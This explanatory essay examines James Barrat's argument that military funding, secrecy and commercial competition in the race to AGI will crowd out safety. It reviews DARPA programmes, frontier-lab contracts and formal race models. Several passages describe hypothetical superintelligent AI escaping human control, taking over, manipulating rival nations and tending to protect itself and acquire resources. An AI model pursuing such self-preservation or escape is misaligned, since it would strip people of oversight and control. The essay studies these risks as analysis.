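# James Barrat on Military AI Funding, DARPA and the Race to AGI

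## Barrat's argument that competition for AGI would leave safety behind

In October 2013 the American documentary filmmaker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, a book for general readers in which he warns that machines cleverer than people could take control of the future. He also argues that defence agencies, rival states and companies all want such machines, that some of the work goes on in secret, and that the competition will leave safety behind.

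Barrat came to AI from filmmaking. *James Barrat*, a profile by the lecture agency Macmillan Speakers, lists films for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS on subjects from the Gospel of Judas to Ebola, and a second book on AI in 2025. In 2000, for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who were optimistic about intelligent machines, and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who was pessimistic. Barrat recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* that Clarke's view went against everything Barrat had thought about AI, and he began interviewing researchers.

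Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a machine far more capable than any person. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence, which he called an intelligence explosion. Because Barrat accepts that idea, he expects AGI to turn into ASI very quickly. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he guessed that we would pass AGI "at a thousand miles an hour". DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense.

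### The four claims

Barrat argues that in the competition for AGI, profit and national security will outweigh caution, even among people who know the danger. He gives three reasons: defence agencies pay for the research, much of the work goes on out of sight, and whoever builds ASI first wins.

Barrat told Science Book a Day (2013) that human-level AI was "job number one" for Google, IBM, DARPA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Two reviews of his book *Our Final Invention* report more specific statements. Derrek Hopper's review, which has the same title as the book, says Barrat writes that DARPA funds part of almost all AI research. Ronald Bailey's review in Reason, *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, adds that much of this DARPA research aims at weaponised AI. Neither reviewer gives a figure.

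A military patron can influence an AI's goals as well as speed up its development. Allison Berke (2016), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US Air Force journal, notes that Barrat asks who will want to build an AI and what their motives suggest about the goals they will give it. If the buyer wants a weapon, nobody can simply require the system to be harmless to people, since its purpose is to harm some of them. Quicksilber (2014), in a blog review titled *Our Final Invention*, doubts that AGI is as near as Barrat thinks but finds his book convincing on this point.

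Barrat expects both companies and militaries to keep their work secret. He told Smithsonian magazine that Google and IBM will not want to share their secrets with competitors, and that the Department of Defense will not want to open its laboratories to China or Israel, nor will those countries want to open theirs to the Americans. Outsiders then cannot tell how far along a project is or what precautions its builders take. Secrecy probably also intensifies the race, because a competitor that cannot see how far behind its rivals are may well assume they are close behind.

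The claim that the first to reach AGI wins depends on the intelligence explosion, which would turn a small lead into a large advantage. With an ordinary product, a rival who is a week late loses about a week's sales. But if two countries each have a machine whose ability doubles every day, and one started a week earlier, the leader's machine is 2⁷ = 128 times as capable as the follower's for as long as both keep doubling. The leader could perhaps then shut the other project down. Barrat has this kind of growth in mind, though the doubling time here is invented, and the late starter would close the gap if improvement slowed.

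Competition then makes caution harder to justify. Testing a system and working out how to control it both take time, and a competitor who thinks a week's lead is decisive will not want to wait a year. John Walker, reviewing the book in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), concludes that the players will support development despite their worries about losing control, because they fear adversaries might get there first. The argument is serious because it doesn't require anyone to be stupid or wicked. A laboratory director who thinks ASI might kill everyone can still reason that closing one laboratory would only let someone less careful build it.

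Barrat talks a lot about DARPA and the Pentagon, but he told Smithsonian magazine that "profit is the main motivation" for the race to AGI. He imagined a virtual human brain at the price of a computer, and then thousands of such brains, each as good as a PhD's, working around the clock on drugs, cancer and weapons. He still held this view four years later, when he cited a McKinsey forecast that AI and automation would create between 10 and 25 trillion dollars of value by 2025. He told Mountain Beltway that this almost ensured "haste, not stewardship". In his view, the military had plenty of money but not the best programmers, who had gone to Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Baidu and others.

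So the race Barrat describes would go on even if the Pentagon stopped paying for AI. Defence adds another rich buyer, one that wants weapons and can classify what it buys. In *Artificial intelligence*, a Washington Post column that followed an interview with Barrat, Matt Miller (2013) describes both an arms race in which the Pentagon and China are "already quietly engaged" and an equally competitive sprint among major firms.

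### Barrat's examples

In the first chapter of *Our Final Invention*, Barrat names seven organisations developing "cognitive architectures": Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems, Vicarious Systems and DARPA. A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind that combines abilities such as memory, learning and reasoning, whereas most AI programs of the time did one job. Barrat writes that the makers hope to reach human-level intelligence, some of them within little more than a decade. DARPA funds research, while the companies on the list carry it out. The list includes no DARPA programme or budget, and it does not show whether the agency wanted a general intelligence or a more useful tool.

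Barrat linked defence money to the neglect of safety most directly when Smithsonian magazine asked him why people had not done more to stop AI from turning on its makers. He answered that many AI makers win contracts with DARPA and "don't want to raise issues they consider political". This mechanism differs from a race, since a contractor with no rivals might still keep quiet to avoid annoying its customer. The explanation is plausible, and Barrat had talked to many of the people concerned, but in the interview he named no contractor and described no contract.

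In the same answer, he also said that some experts thought AGI too distant to worry about and that others suffered from normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that a disaster that has not happened yet will not happen. In Miller's column, normalcy bias is the only explanation given for why everyone Barrat had talked to knew of the risk but no one spent any time on it. Barrat blames ignorance in a passage on page 158 of the book, quoted in Gareth John's hostile review, *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (2016). He writes that only a minority of the AGI makers he met had read anything by the few groups that study the dangers, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Unless that changes, he has no doubt that their "sprint" from AGI to ASI will lack adequate safeguards.

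A popular book might help if researchers neglect safety because they have not read about the risks or cannot quite believe in them. But if they neglect it because a rival would otherwise overtake them, they could agree with the book and still not change what they do.

The best-known part of the secrecy claim concerns stealth companies. Hopper, citing pages 37 to 39, reports that Barrat uses the term for firms that operate without publicity, whether small start-ups or ventures backed by a corporation such as Google, and thinks they make the pace of AI development hard to follow. Walker's review at Fourmilab adds divisions inside known companies and classified government work. When Mountain Beltway asked about secrecy in 2017, Barrat cited a company of the investor Peter Thiel, which he did not name but said had helped the NSA spy on Americans. If he was right, a private company's secrecy served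 a government agency, but the example concerns surveillance and gives no reason to think that anyone was hiding an AGI project. Hidden projects are hard to cite, which makes the claim hard to support or refute.

The figure of 56 nations has similar limits. In the chapter, Barrat writes that fifty-six countries "have or are developing battlefield robots" and that a race is on to make the robots autonomous and intelligent. In the Smithsonian interview, this became 56 nations that are developing them. The number is evidence that many governments want machines that can fight, perhaps without supervision, but not that any of them are trying to build AGI, since a robot can patrol a border or pick out a tank with much narrower skills. Barrat connects the two by arguing that armed forces will turn each generation of AI into weapons on the way to AGI. He said the low point of his research was realising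 that the most advanced AI would go into weapons.

Barrat used the NSA to show that AI can do harm before AGI exists. The agency had gathered phone records, emails and contact lists on an enormous scale, and he told Science Book a Day that this data would have been useless without data-mining software, which he counts as AI. In his view, the NSA had built tools too powerful for it to use responsibly and had used them to violate the First and Fourth Amendments of the US Constitution. The example illustrates the problem of secrecy and the danger an AI's owner can pose. It is less relevant to haste, because Barrat does not suggest that a competitor was rushing the NSA.

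Barrat's most frequent comparison is with nuclear fission, which, like AI, is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. "With advanced AI, we're in the 1930s right now," he writes, and he doubts that we would survive if it were introduced as abruptly as fission was. He told Mountain Beltway that people first thought of splitting the atom as a source of free energy, then made a weapon of it, then spent fifty years in an arms race, and that the world would have been better off if nobody had developed fission in secret. His chronology is loose. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission only in December 1938 and published it within weeks; the secret work was on the bomb. The correction does little damage to Barrat's argument, because governments moved work on an open discovery into secret once they saw its military value, which is close to what he feared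 for AI.

### The mice and the cats

In the same chapter, Barrat combines these elements in a fable about two rival nations, the mice and the cats, that both have the skill to build an ASI.

Barrat writes that the mice might have begun work on ASI to defend themselves against the ASI they expect from the cats, or to get rid of the cats for good. He does not spell out the cats' side, but a machine that can defend the mice can also attack the cats, so the cats have a reason to build one whatever the mice intend. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself threaten the other.

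First-mover advantage, the gain from reaching a technology before one's rivals, then speeds up both projects. Barrat compares it to moving first in chess, but the advantage he describes is much greater than in chess, where the second player can still win. He says the first AI that can improve itself "is already the winner" because of how fast it could keep improving.

Barrat argues that whoever controls ASI controls the world, but adds that perhaps nobody can control it. Rivalry makes control harder because a superintelligent machine could exploit it. The machine could promise to protect one nation from whatever its rival invents, or argue that the world would be better off under one nation than the other. A nation that believes it has won also cannot be sure that its rival doesn't believe the same.

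Barrat mentions an ASI nonproliferation treaty only at this point, when he allows for the "off chance" that nations X and Y have already agreed on one. He thinks people would still be in a weak bargaining position, because the treaty is between X and Y, and by now the greatest enemy is the ASI, which isn't a party to it.

That conclusion is narrower than it may seem, because an ASI already exists when Barrat brings up the treaty, so the treaty has either failed or come too late. The fable doesn't cover an agreement that stops both nations before either has built anything, which is what most people would want a nonproliferation treaty to do.

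The fable's prize, control of the world, is another weak point, because it is a reason to hurry only for someone who expects to control the machine. If the mice were convinced that an ASI would obey nobody, they would gain nothing by finishing ahead of the cats. Barrat's race therefore needs competitors who believe in the power of ASI but are less sure of the danger, or who think they would at least handle it better than the other side. Such people are easy to imagine, but persuading them of the danger would weaken the race. Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, a mostly favourable review by the risk researcher Seth Baum, offers a similar reason for hope, which is that destroying humanity is in no one's interest.

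### I. J. Good's change of mind

Barrat's most striking source is I. J. Good, who came up with the idea of the intelligence explosion. Good broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later taught statistics at Virginia Tech. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. People remember the paper for its remark that this machine would be the last invention anyone need make, but they tend to omit the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

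*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from Barrat's book, describes his trip to Blacksburg, Virginia, to talk to friends of Good, who had died in 2009, aged 92. Barrat asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and companion of thirty years, whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion. Pendleton said that Good had changed his mind about it, but still needed to look through Good's papers. On Barrat's last day, Pendleton gave him copies of some of them, including a short autobiography that Good had written in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award. Nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Pendleton knew it existed. He read it in his car.

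Writing about himself in the third person, Good quoted the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". His reason was that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared humanity to lemmings.

The note is excellent evidence of what Good believed at 82, but weaker evidence that competition would defeat every attempt at restraint, because Good only "suspects" this and his few playful lines of autobiography do not explain how it would happen. Still, the note shows a remarkable reversal. In the 1960s, on Barrat's reading, Good hoped an ultraintelligent machine would get us out of our troubles, including the arms race. By 1998 he suspected that rivalry between nations would prevent anyone from stopping the machine.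 His explanation differs slightly from Barrat's, since he blames competition between countries and leaves out the profit motive, which Barrat puts first.

### Why Barrat rejects relinquishment, and what he proposes

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed "relinquishment", which means abandoning whole fields of research that are too dangerous to pursue. According to Bailey's review in Reason, Barrat rejects this as infeasible. Bailey writes that a ban on open research would drive the work out of sight, to rogue regimes and criminal organisations. John attributes much the same view to Barrat, that others would go on pursuing AGI even if we gave it up, and adds "maybe" basement hackers to the list. Barrat's argument about competition therefore applies to a ban as well, because a ban would stop only the developers who obey it, and they are likely to be the careful ones.

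Barrat's own proposals therefore let developers keep working but try to get them to talk to each other. One is a conference. In the 1970s, biologists who were learning to splice DNA from different organisms suspended their experiments, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on basic safety rules. Barrat credits those rules with the genetically modified crops and the promise of gene therapy that followed, and told Smithsonian magazine that "so far as we know" there had been no accidents. He said it was time for an Asilomar conference on AI.

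His other proposal is a permanent body "like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in partnership with corporations". Including companies fits his view of who is racing, because an organisation of governments alone would leave out Google and IBM. The atomic energy agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, but Barrat describes a partnership in which AI makers share ideas about security, and he does not mention inspectors. The secrecy he complains of would also hinder inspection, because inspectors have to know where to go.

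The book seems to offer little more detail. Baum, in Scientific American, counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do and called it the book's weak spot, while Bailey found no grand proposals for regulating or banning AI. Barrat named solutions as the question he had left unanswered. He also recognized that neither the companies nor the Department of Defense would want openness, and he looked to the public to push them. In 2017 he was still telling Mountain Beltway that enough informed people could force businesses to develop AI with safety in mind and would vote for measures to that end, although he said the field was moving very fast and "behind closed doors".

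## What DARPA paid for, and how much AGI work was secret

Hopper, citing Barrat's book, reports that DARPA funds part of almost all AI research, and Bailey adds in Reason that much of that research is aimed at making weapons. Nobody can check these claims exactly without a count of grants, but the history of DARPA's programmes gives a fair idea of how accurate they are.

The first claim fits the 1980s better than 2013. In the mid-1980s DARPA was the largest single funder of American computer science, although the field received only about a tenth of the agency's budget. Alspector and Dietterich (2020) report in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* that the agency paid for work on speech recognition from 1971 and on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, from 1988. In 2009 it started a programme on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.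 DARPA supported the writing of this history, so their judgements may be generous, but the dates show that the agency backed deep learning before it was fashionable.

An agency can fund projects in every part of a field and still pay for only a small share of the work. The program that made deep learning famous by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012 came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. Hinton had moved to Canada in the 1980s partly because he did not want to depend on Pentagon money. The blog post *What Keeps AI Experts Up at Night?* (2015) puts DARPA's total budget, which covered everything from biology to complex weapons, at $2.9 billion. Google spent more than twice that on research and development in 2013.

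### Four DARPA programmes

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993, came closest to what Barrat feared. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts its cost at an extra $1 billion and describes a plan built in layers. Better chips would make faster computers possible, the computers would run AI software, and the result would be machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. DARPA's director won support for the programme by appealing to worries in Congress about Japanese technology, which gave it a foreign rival.

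The armed services wanted products, so DARPA promised the Army a robotic vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy software for managing battles. The vehicle reached about 5 km/h cross-country and completed roughly three-quarters of its test runs before DARPA cancelled it in 1988. The pilot's assistant combined five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. These systems produced conflicting advice for the pilot when engineers first connected them.

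Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, and that its managers moved on to supercomputing. John Alic, reviewing their book in *Issues in Science and Technology* ("Computer technology"), calls it misleading to label the programme a failure, since its goals kept changing and complex technologies take a long time to mature. That seems fair to the engineering, but DARPA also set out to build thinking machines, with a competitor in mind, and did not succeed after spending ten years and a billion dollars.

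The Personalized Assistant that Learns, a program that began in 2003, aimed to build a software secretary that would sort email, arrange meetings and help prepare presentations. Press accounts put its cost at around $150 million. Much of the difficulty was getting separately trained programs to help each other. In an example from Alspector and Dietterich, one program sorted emails by project and another sorted documents. When a user filed an email under a project, the system treated the attachments as part of the same project and used them to train the document sorter. The document sorter's improved guesses could then help the email sorter.

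The Army received a version for its command posts. SRI International, the Californian research institute that led one of the two teams, spun off the company Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Combining many abilities in one system is a step towards general intelligence, and some DARPA managers saw it that way, but they ordered an office assistant.

Under SyNAPSE, a hardware programme that DARPA launched in 2008, researchers tried to build chips that imitate the brain's neurons and synapses and use very little power. IBM received more than $50 million and in 2014 unveiled the TrueNorth chip, which had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the programme's long-term ambition was to reach something like that scale. A chip that size would still need something more to make it intelligent. Today's leading language models run on graphics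 processors and similar chips, which work quite differently from SyNAPSE's.

The AI Next campaign followed in September 2018. DARPA (2018) announced "more than $2 billion" for it, while Harwell's *Defense Department pledges billions toward artificial intelligence research* (2018) reported up to $2 billion over five years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quoted the agency's director, Steven Walker, calling it a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan". The total, about $400 million a year, covered all of DARPA's AI work, including programmes already under way.

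Walker did not expect the campaign to produce AGI. He wanted machines with "human-like communication and reasoning capabilities" that could cope with situations their training had not covered. Taken alone, that sounds like AGI, but the campaign's list of uses included vetting people for security clearances within a week. In 2018 Walker told the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius that "we're a long way off from a generalized AI", even with the research DARPA was then pursuing, and that the dangers of AI did not keep him up at night.

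His colleagues remained cautious after ChatGPT. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's information office, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that he did not know how far current methods could go, but doubted that they guaranteed anything like human-level intelligence. By then about 70% of DARPA's programmes used AI or autonomy in some form, up from 80 out of 250 (32%) in 2018. The agency had become more interested in AI, but if it had been racing to build AGI, it would probably have had more faith in the leading method.

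### Weapons and reliability

Bailey's claim about weapons is more accurate if it means military use in general. Walker (2017) told a Senate committee that DARPA aims even its most basic research at national security from the start. Sometimes DARPA delivers a new capability directly to the armed forces, and sometimes it opens a field, lets private companies develop it, and then adds "secret sauce" to their products for military use. The first success he listed was a long-range anti-ship missile.

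Much of the AI work was less directly related to combat, such as detecting forged images or repairing software flaws. Some of it was safety research, which complicates Barrat's suggestion that defence money leads researchers to neglect safety. Turek described a programme to defend image-recognition systems against tricks, such as a sticker that gets a tank identified as a school bus. He wanted AI that "we can bet our lives on".

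This kind of safety means that the machine does its job even when an enemy tries to confuse it. It would do little to restrain a machine smarter than its owners, which was Barrat's worry. Jason Matheny, then head of IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, drew the same distinction. He was much less worried about Skynet, the defence computer that turns on humans in the *Terminator* films, than about badly engineered software, according to Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn't Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018). So senior officials did discuss the risks of AI in public, but they gave priority to different risks than Barrat did.

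### What became of the organisations Barrat named

Of the companies Barrat listed as builders of cognitive architectures, only Google became a leader in general-purpose AI. It bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. In 2017, Google's own researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. The transformer is very different from the hand-designed minds that the term "cognitive architecture" usually suggests.

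The smaller companies had more modest results. Vicarious turned to robotics, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought it in 2022 for about $100 million. Numenta kept studying the cortex and looking for ways to make AI more efficient. Cycorp's staff spent decades writing common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, but the company had not reached human-level intelligence when its founder, Douglas Lenat, died in 2023. Ben Goertzel of Novamente moved on to open-source AGI projects. Steve Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems is now best remembered for an idea Barrat took up, that a machine with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources.

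Barrat mentioned IBM alongside Google, but IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022 and does not make the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic make those models, and neither company existed when he wrote.

Barrat's list omits DeepMind, whose founders started it in 2010 to build general intelligence and sought little publicity before Google bought it. It is the best example of a stealth company in Barrat's sense, and its omission gives some support to his complaint that such companies are hard to follow.

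Private investors paid for most of what came next. OpenAI began with donations and then took billions from Microsoft, while Amazon and Google put billions into Anthropic. Universities and public agencies, including DARPA, had paid for much of the earlier science, but they did not pay to train the models that now lead the field. It is hard to say how long deep learning would have taken without that earlier funding.

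### Private money and military customers

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips for AI. DARPA's AI Next cost about $400 million a year, a thousandth as much. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because buildings cost more than research and the companies' data centres do other work too. Even if only a tenth of the companies' spending went on AI, it would still be a hundred times the annual cost of AI Next.

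Researchers went to DARPA for money in the 1980s, but because of the gap the agency now relies on companies for AI. Turek said that the defence department was short of data and computing power, since the best models learn from practically everything on the internet. For a contest it launched in 2023 to find and fix software flaws, DARPA arranged for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to give competitors access to their models.

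The Pentagon has since become a customer of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the summer of 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million equals two years of AI Next funding, but the contracts were for adapting and using models that the companies were building anyway.

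Official language has also become more competitive. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and turn the armed forces into an "AI-first" fighting force. Peter Quaranto quotes the strategy in an article on the AI arms race for the University of Notre Dame's *Peace Policy*.

The Maven targeting system shows how quickly a commercial model can reach the battlefield. Google worked on the original Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took on a larger role. Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. The system was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,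 said a human makes the final decision.

Barrat's prediction that armed forces would turn each generation of AI into weapons therefore looks accurate. His account of who would drive the research looks more accurate about companies, which he had put first, than about the military. The Pentagon adopted a general-purpose model that a private company had developed largely with investors' money.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that there is a military arms race in AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he pointed out that AI makes up about 1% of the US defence budget. On a budget of around $850 billion, that is about $8.5 billion a year, which is far more than DARPA spends on AI but hardly an all-out effort to win.

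Scharre sees an "adoption competition" instead. He argues that finding the best way to use a technology matters most in a military revolution, and having it first matters less. An army with tanks still has to work out what to do with them. This directly challenges Barrat's claim of a first-mover advantage, at least for the AI that armies use now. The argument is less convincing for an intelligence explosion, in which the machine itself might work out how best to use its abilities.

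The 1% figure also leaves out the private companies that do most of the spending, so a race to AGI could be under way without showing up much in the defence budget. Scharre does fear that military competition will lead armed forces to hand more decisions to machines, because their enemies' machines are faster, until a war can escalate before anyone has time to stop it. He expects that to take decades.

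### How much was secret

DARPA publishes much of its AI work, and companies and universities compete openly for its money, but it could still have a classified AGI project. Roland and Shiman had unusually good access for outsiders because DARPA had commissioned their history, but they never saw all the files it had promised them. They found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees. They saw no sign of a cover-up. Officials just couldn't understand why historians wanted to read the files.

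The commercial race has been much more public than Barrat expected. The leading developers sell their models to the public and publicize each new one heavily, because they need customers and investors. Their projects would also be difficult to hide, since they need enormous data centres. Safe Superintelligence is probably the closest to a stealth company among recent AI developers. It had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product, but its founders announced its existence and purpose on the day they launched it.

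The companies do hide how their models work and what the unreleased ones can do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as one reason. Barrat had predicted that Google and IBM would behave this way. Laboratories also test new models before selling them, so for weeks or months their staff know about abilities that the public does not.

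A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 showed how much that gap can matter. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

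Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*) and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They have a good reason, since a published method would help anyone who wanted to break the encryption, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge how serious the problem is. The government's notices did not settle the matter. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*).

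The New York Times reported that the NSA had also privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the story when Faisal (2026) summarised it on 4 December in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The joint statement the next day did not announce a pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had asked the labs to pause, that it was unclear whether all of them did, and that the secret had held for months.

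Barrat was right that important AI work would happen out of public view and that a security agency would be close to it. He did not foresee that the NSA, which he counted among the competitors for human-level AI, would try to slow the work down. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results, so rivalry between states also contributed to the request for restraint.

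VandeHei goes further and describes the NSA's role as "like a secret regulatory regime". He writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names no source and none of the models. If he is right, someone outside the companies is checking the most advanced systems before release, which Barrat would presumably welcome. But the public cannot tell what the NSA tests for or whether a company can refuse.

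## Whether competition must defeat caution

Companies turned out to be the main competitors for AGI, but Barrat's reasoning applies to any competitors. It assumes four things: being first is decisive, safety work takes time, rivals cannot check on each other, and nobody can enforce a limit. A laboratory that could come second without losing much, or could see that its rivals had stopped, would have much less reason to hurry.

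### The four premises

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out all four premises two years before Barrat's book, in a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers first tested nuclear bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States never turned its four-year lead into lasting control. Shulman and Armstrong argue that in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough to disarm a nuclear rival safely. That depends on the explosion being very fast, and nobody knows whether it would be.

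They also explain why safety might slow developers down. Extra computing power lets an AI think faster or run as many copies, which speeds up research but makes it impossible for people to supervise the work in detail. But some safety work helps a developer compete, since customers want systems that follow instructions.

Shulman and Armstrong were pessimistic about verification because AI research needed only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to watch both throughout a country. Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*, because other states could easily spot the data centres that an ASI project would now need. They concede that this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Finding a data centre by satellite also doesn't reveal what its owners are training there.

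Enforcement looks harder, because other states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but one that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be too strong to punish. Barrat quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in a passage that readers have posted on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*. Vinge argued in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of the result, and that a law against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first.

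### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the same month as Barrat's book, turned this reasoning into a simple game. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

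A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and runs from 0 to 1. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The paper gives the leader's safety as Δ/*e* without showing the steps, but they are short. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays when

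*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

To stay in front, the leader can afford safety of at most Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

Suppose the lead is 0.2. At *e* = 1 the leader can maintain safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At *e* = 0.5 it can maintain 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. The follower could then win by dropping its safety just below 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. When *e* falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

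The best support for Barrat's argument is that disaster is likely in this game even though no player is stupid, badly informed or indifferent to it. But the scoring assumes the second premise, since every unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, and the teams cannot make agreements. Nobody can measure Δ or *e* for two real laboratories either, so the percentages show the direction of an effect and are not forecasts.

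The paper also varies the number of teams and what they know. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where *e* = 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

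Extra teams nearly always make things worse. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Ignorance is always safest in the model, which conflicts with Barrat's view that secrecy made the race worse. In another passage on Goodreads, he compares the race to the Cold War threat of mutual destruction "without any commonsense brakes", because nobody will know who is ahead and "everyone will assume someone else is". Ignorant teams in the model correctly judge that each has an equal chance of winning, rather than assuming they are behind.

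Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a conclusion closer to Barrat's. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once. If each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, slow development becomes harder to sustain, presumably because a firm that holds back cannot tell in time whether the other has sped up. Real laboratories also adjust as they go, so Barrat is probably right about secrecy wherever rivals might otherwise restrain one another.

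Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much an enforceable limit might reduce the danger of a race. In the model, three laboratories race from an AI that can automate programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a limit, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, and the gap between the two cases is smaller if the danger is lower. When only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit disappears. A director who refuses to stop alone may therefore be reasoning sensibly, and still be much better off under a rule that binds everyone.

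### Whether winning is worth the risk

Baum offers the main objection. He agrees that economic and military pressures push AI forward, but thinks people could use those pressures to avoid dangerous AI, since "it's in no one's interest for humanity to get destroyed". He is a friendly critic who knows Barrat and advises MIRI without pay. The only measure he suggests is a ban on high-frequency trading as a first step, which falls far short of what restraining two superpowers would require.

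The objection exposes a tension in the fable of the mice and the cats, where Barrat makes control of the world the prize but doubts that anyone can control an ASI. He goes further in the Goodreads passage about the Cold War, where the winner "won't take all" and is only the first to face the Busy Child, his name for an AI that has begun to improve itself.

In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, Baum is saying that *e* is small. Suppose a team thinks going from losing the race to extinction is ten times as bad as going from winning to losing. Then *e* is 1/11, and a leader ahead by 0.2 can maintain full safety. But if the two teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero however small *e* is, because each can always win by being slightly less careful than the other.

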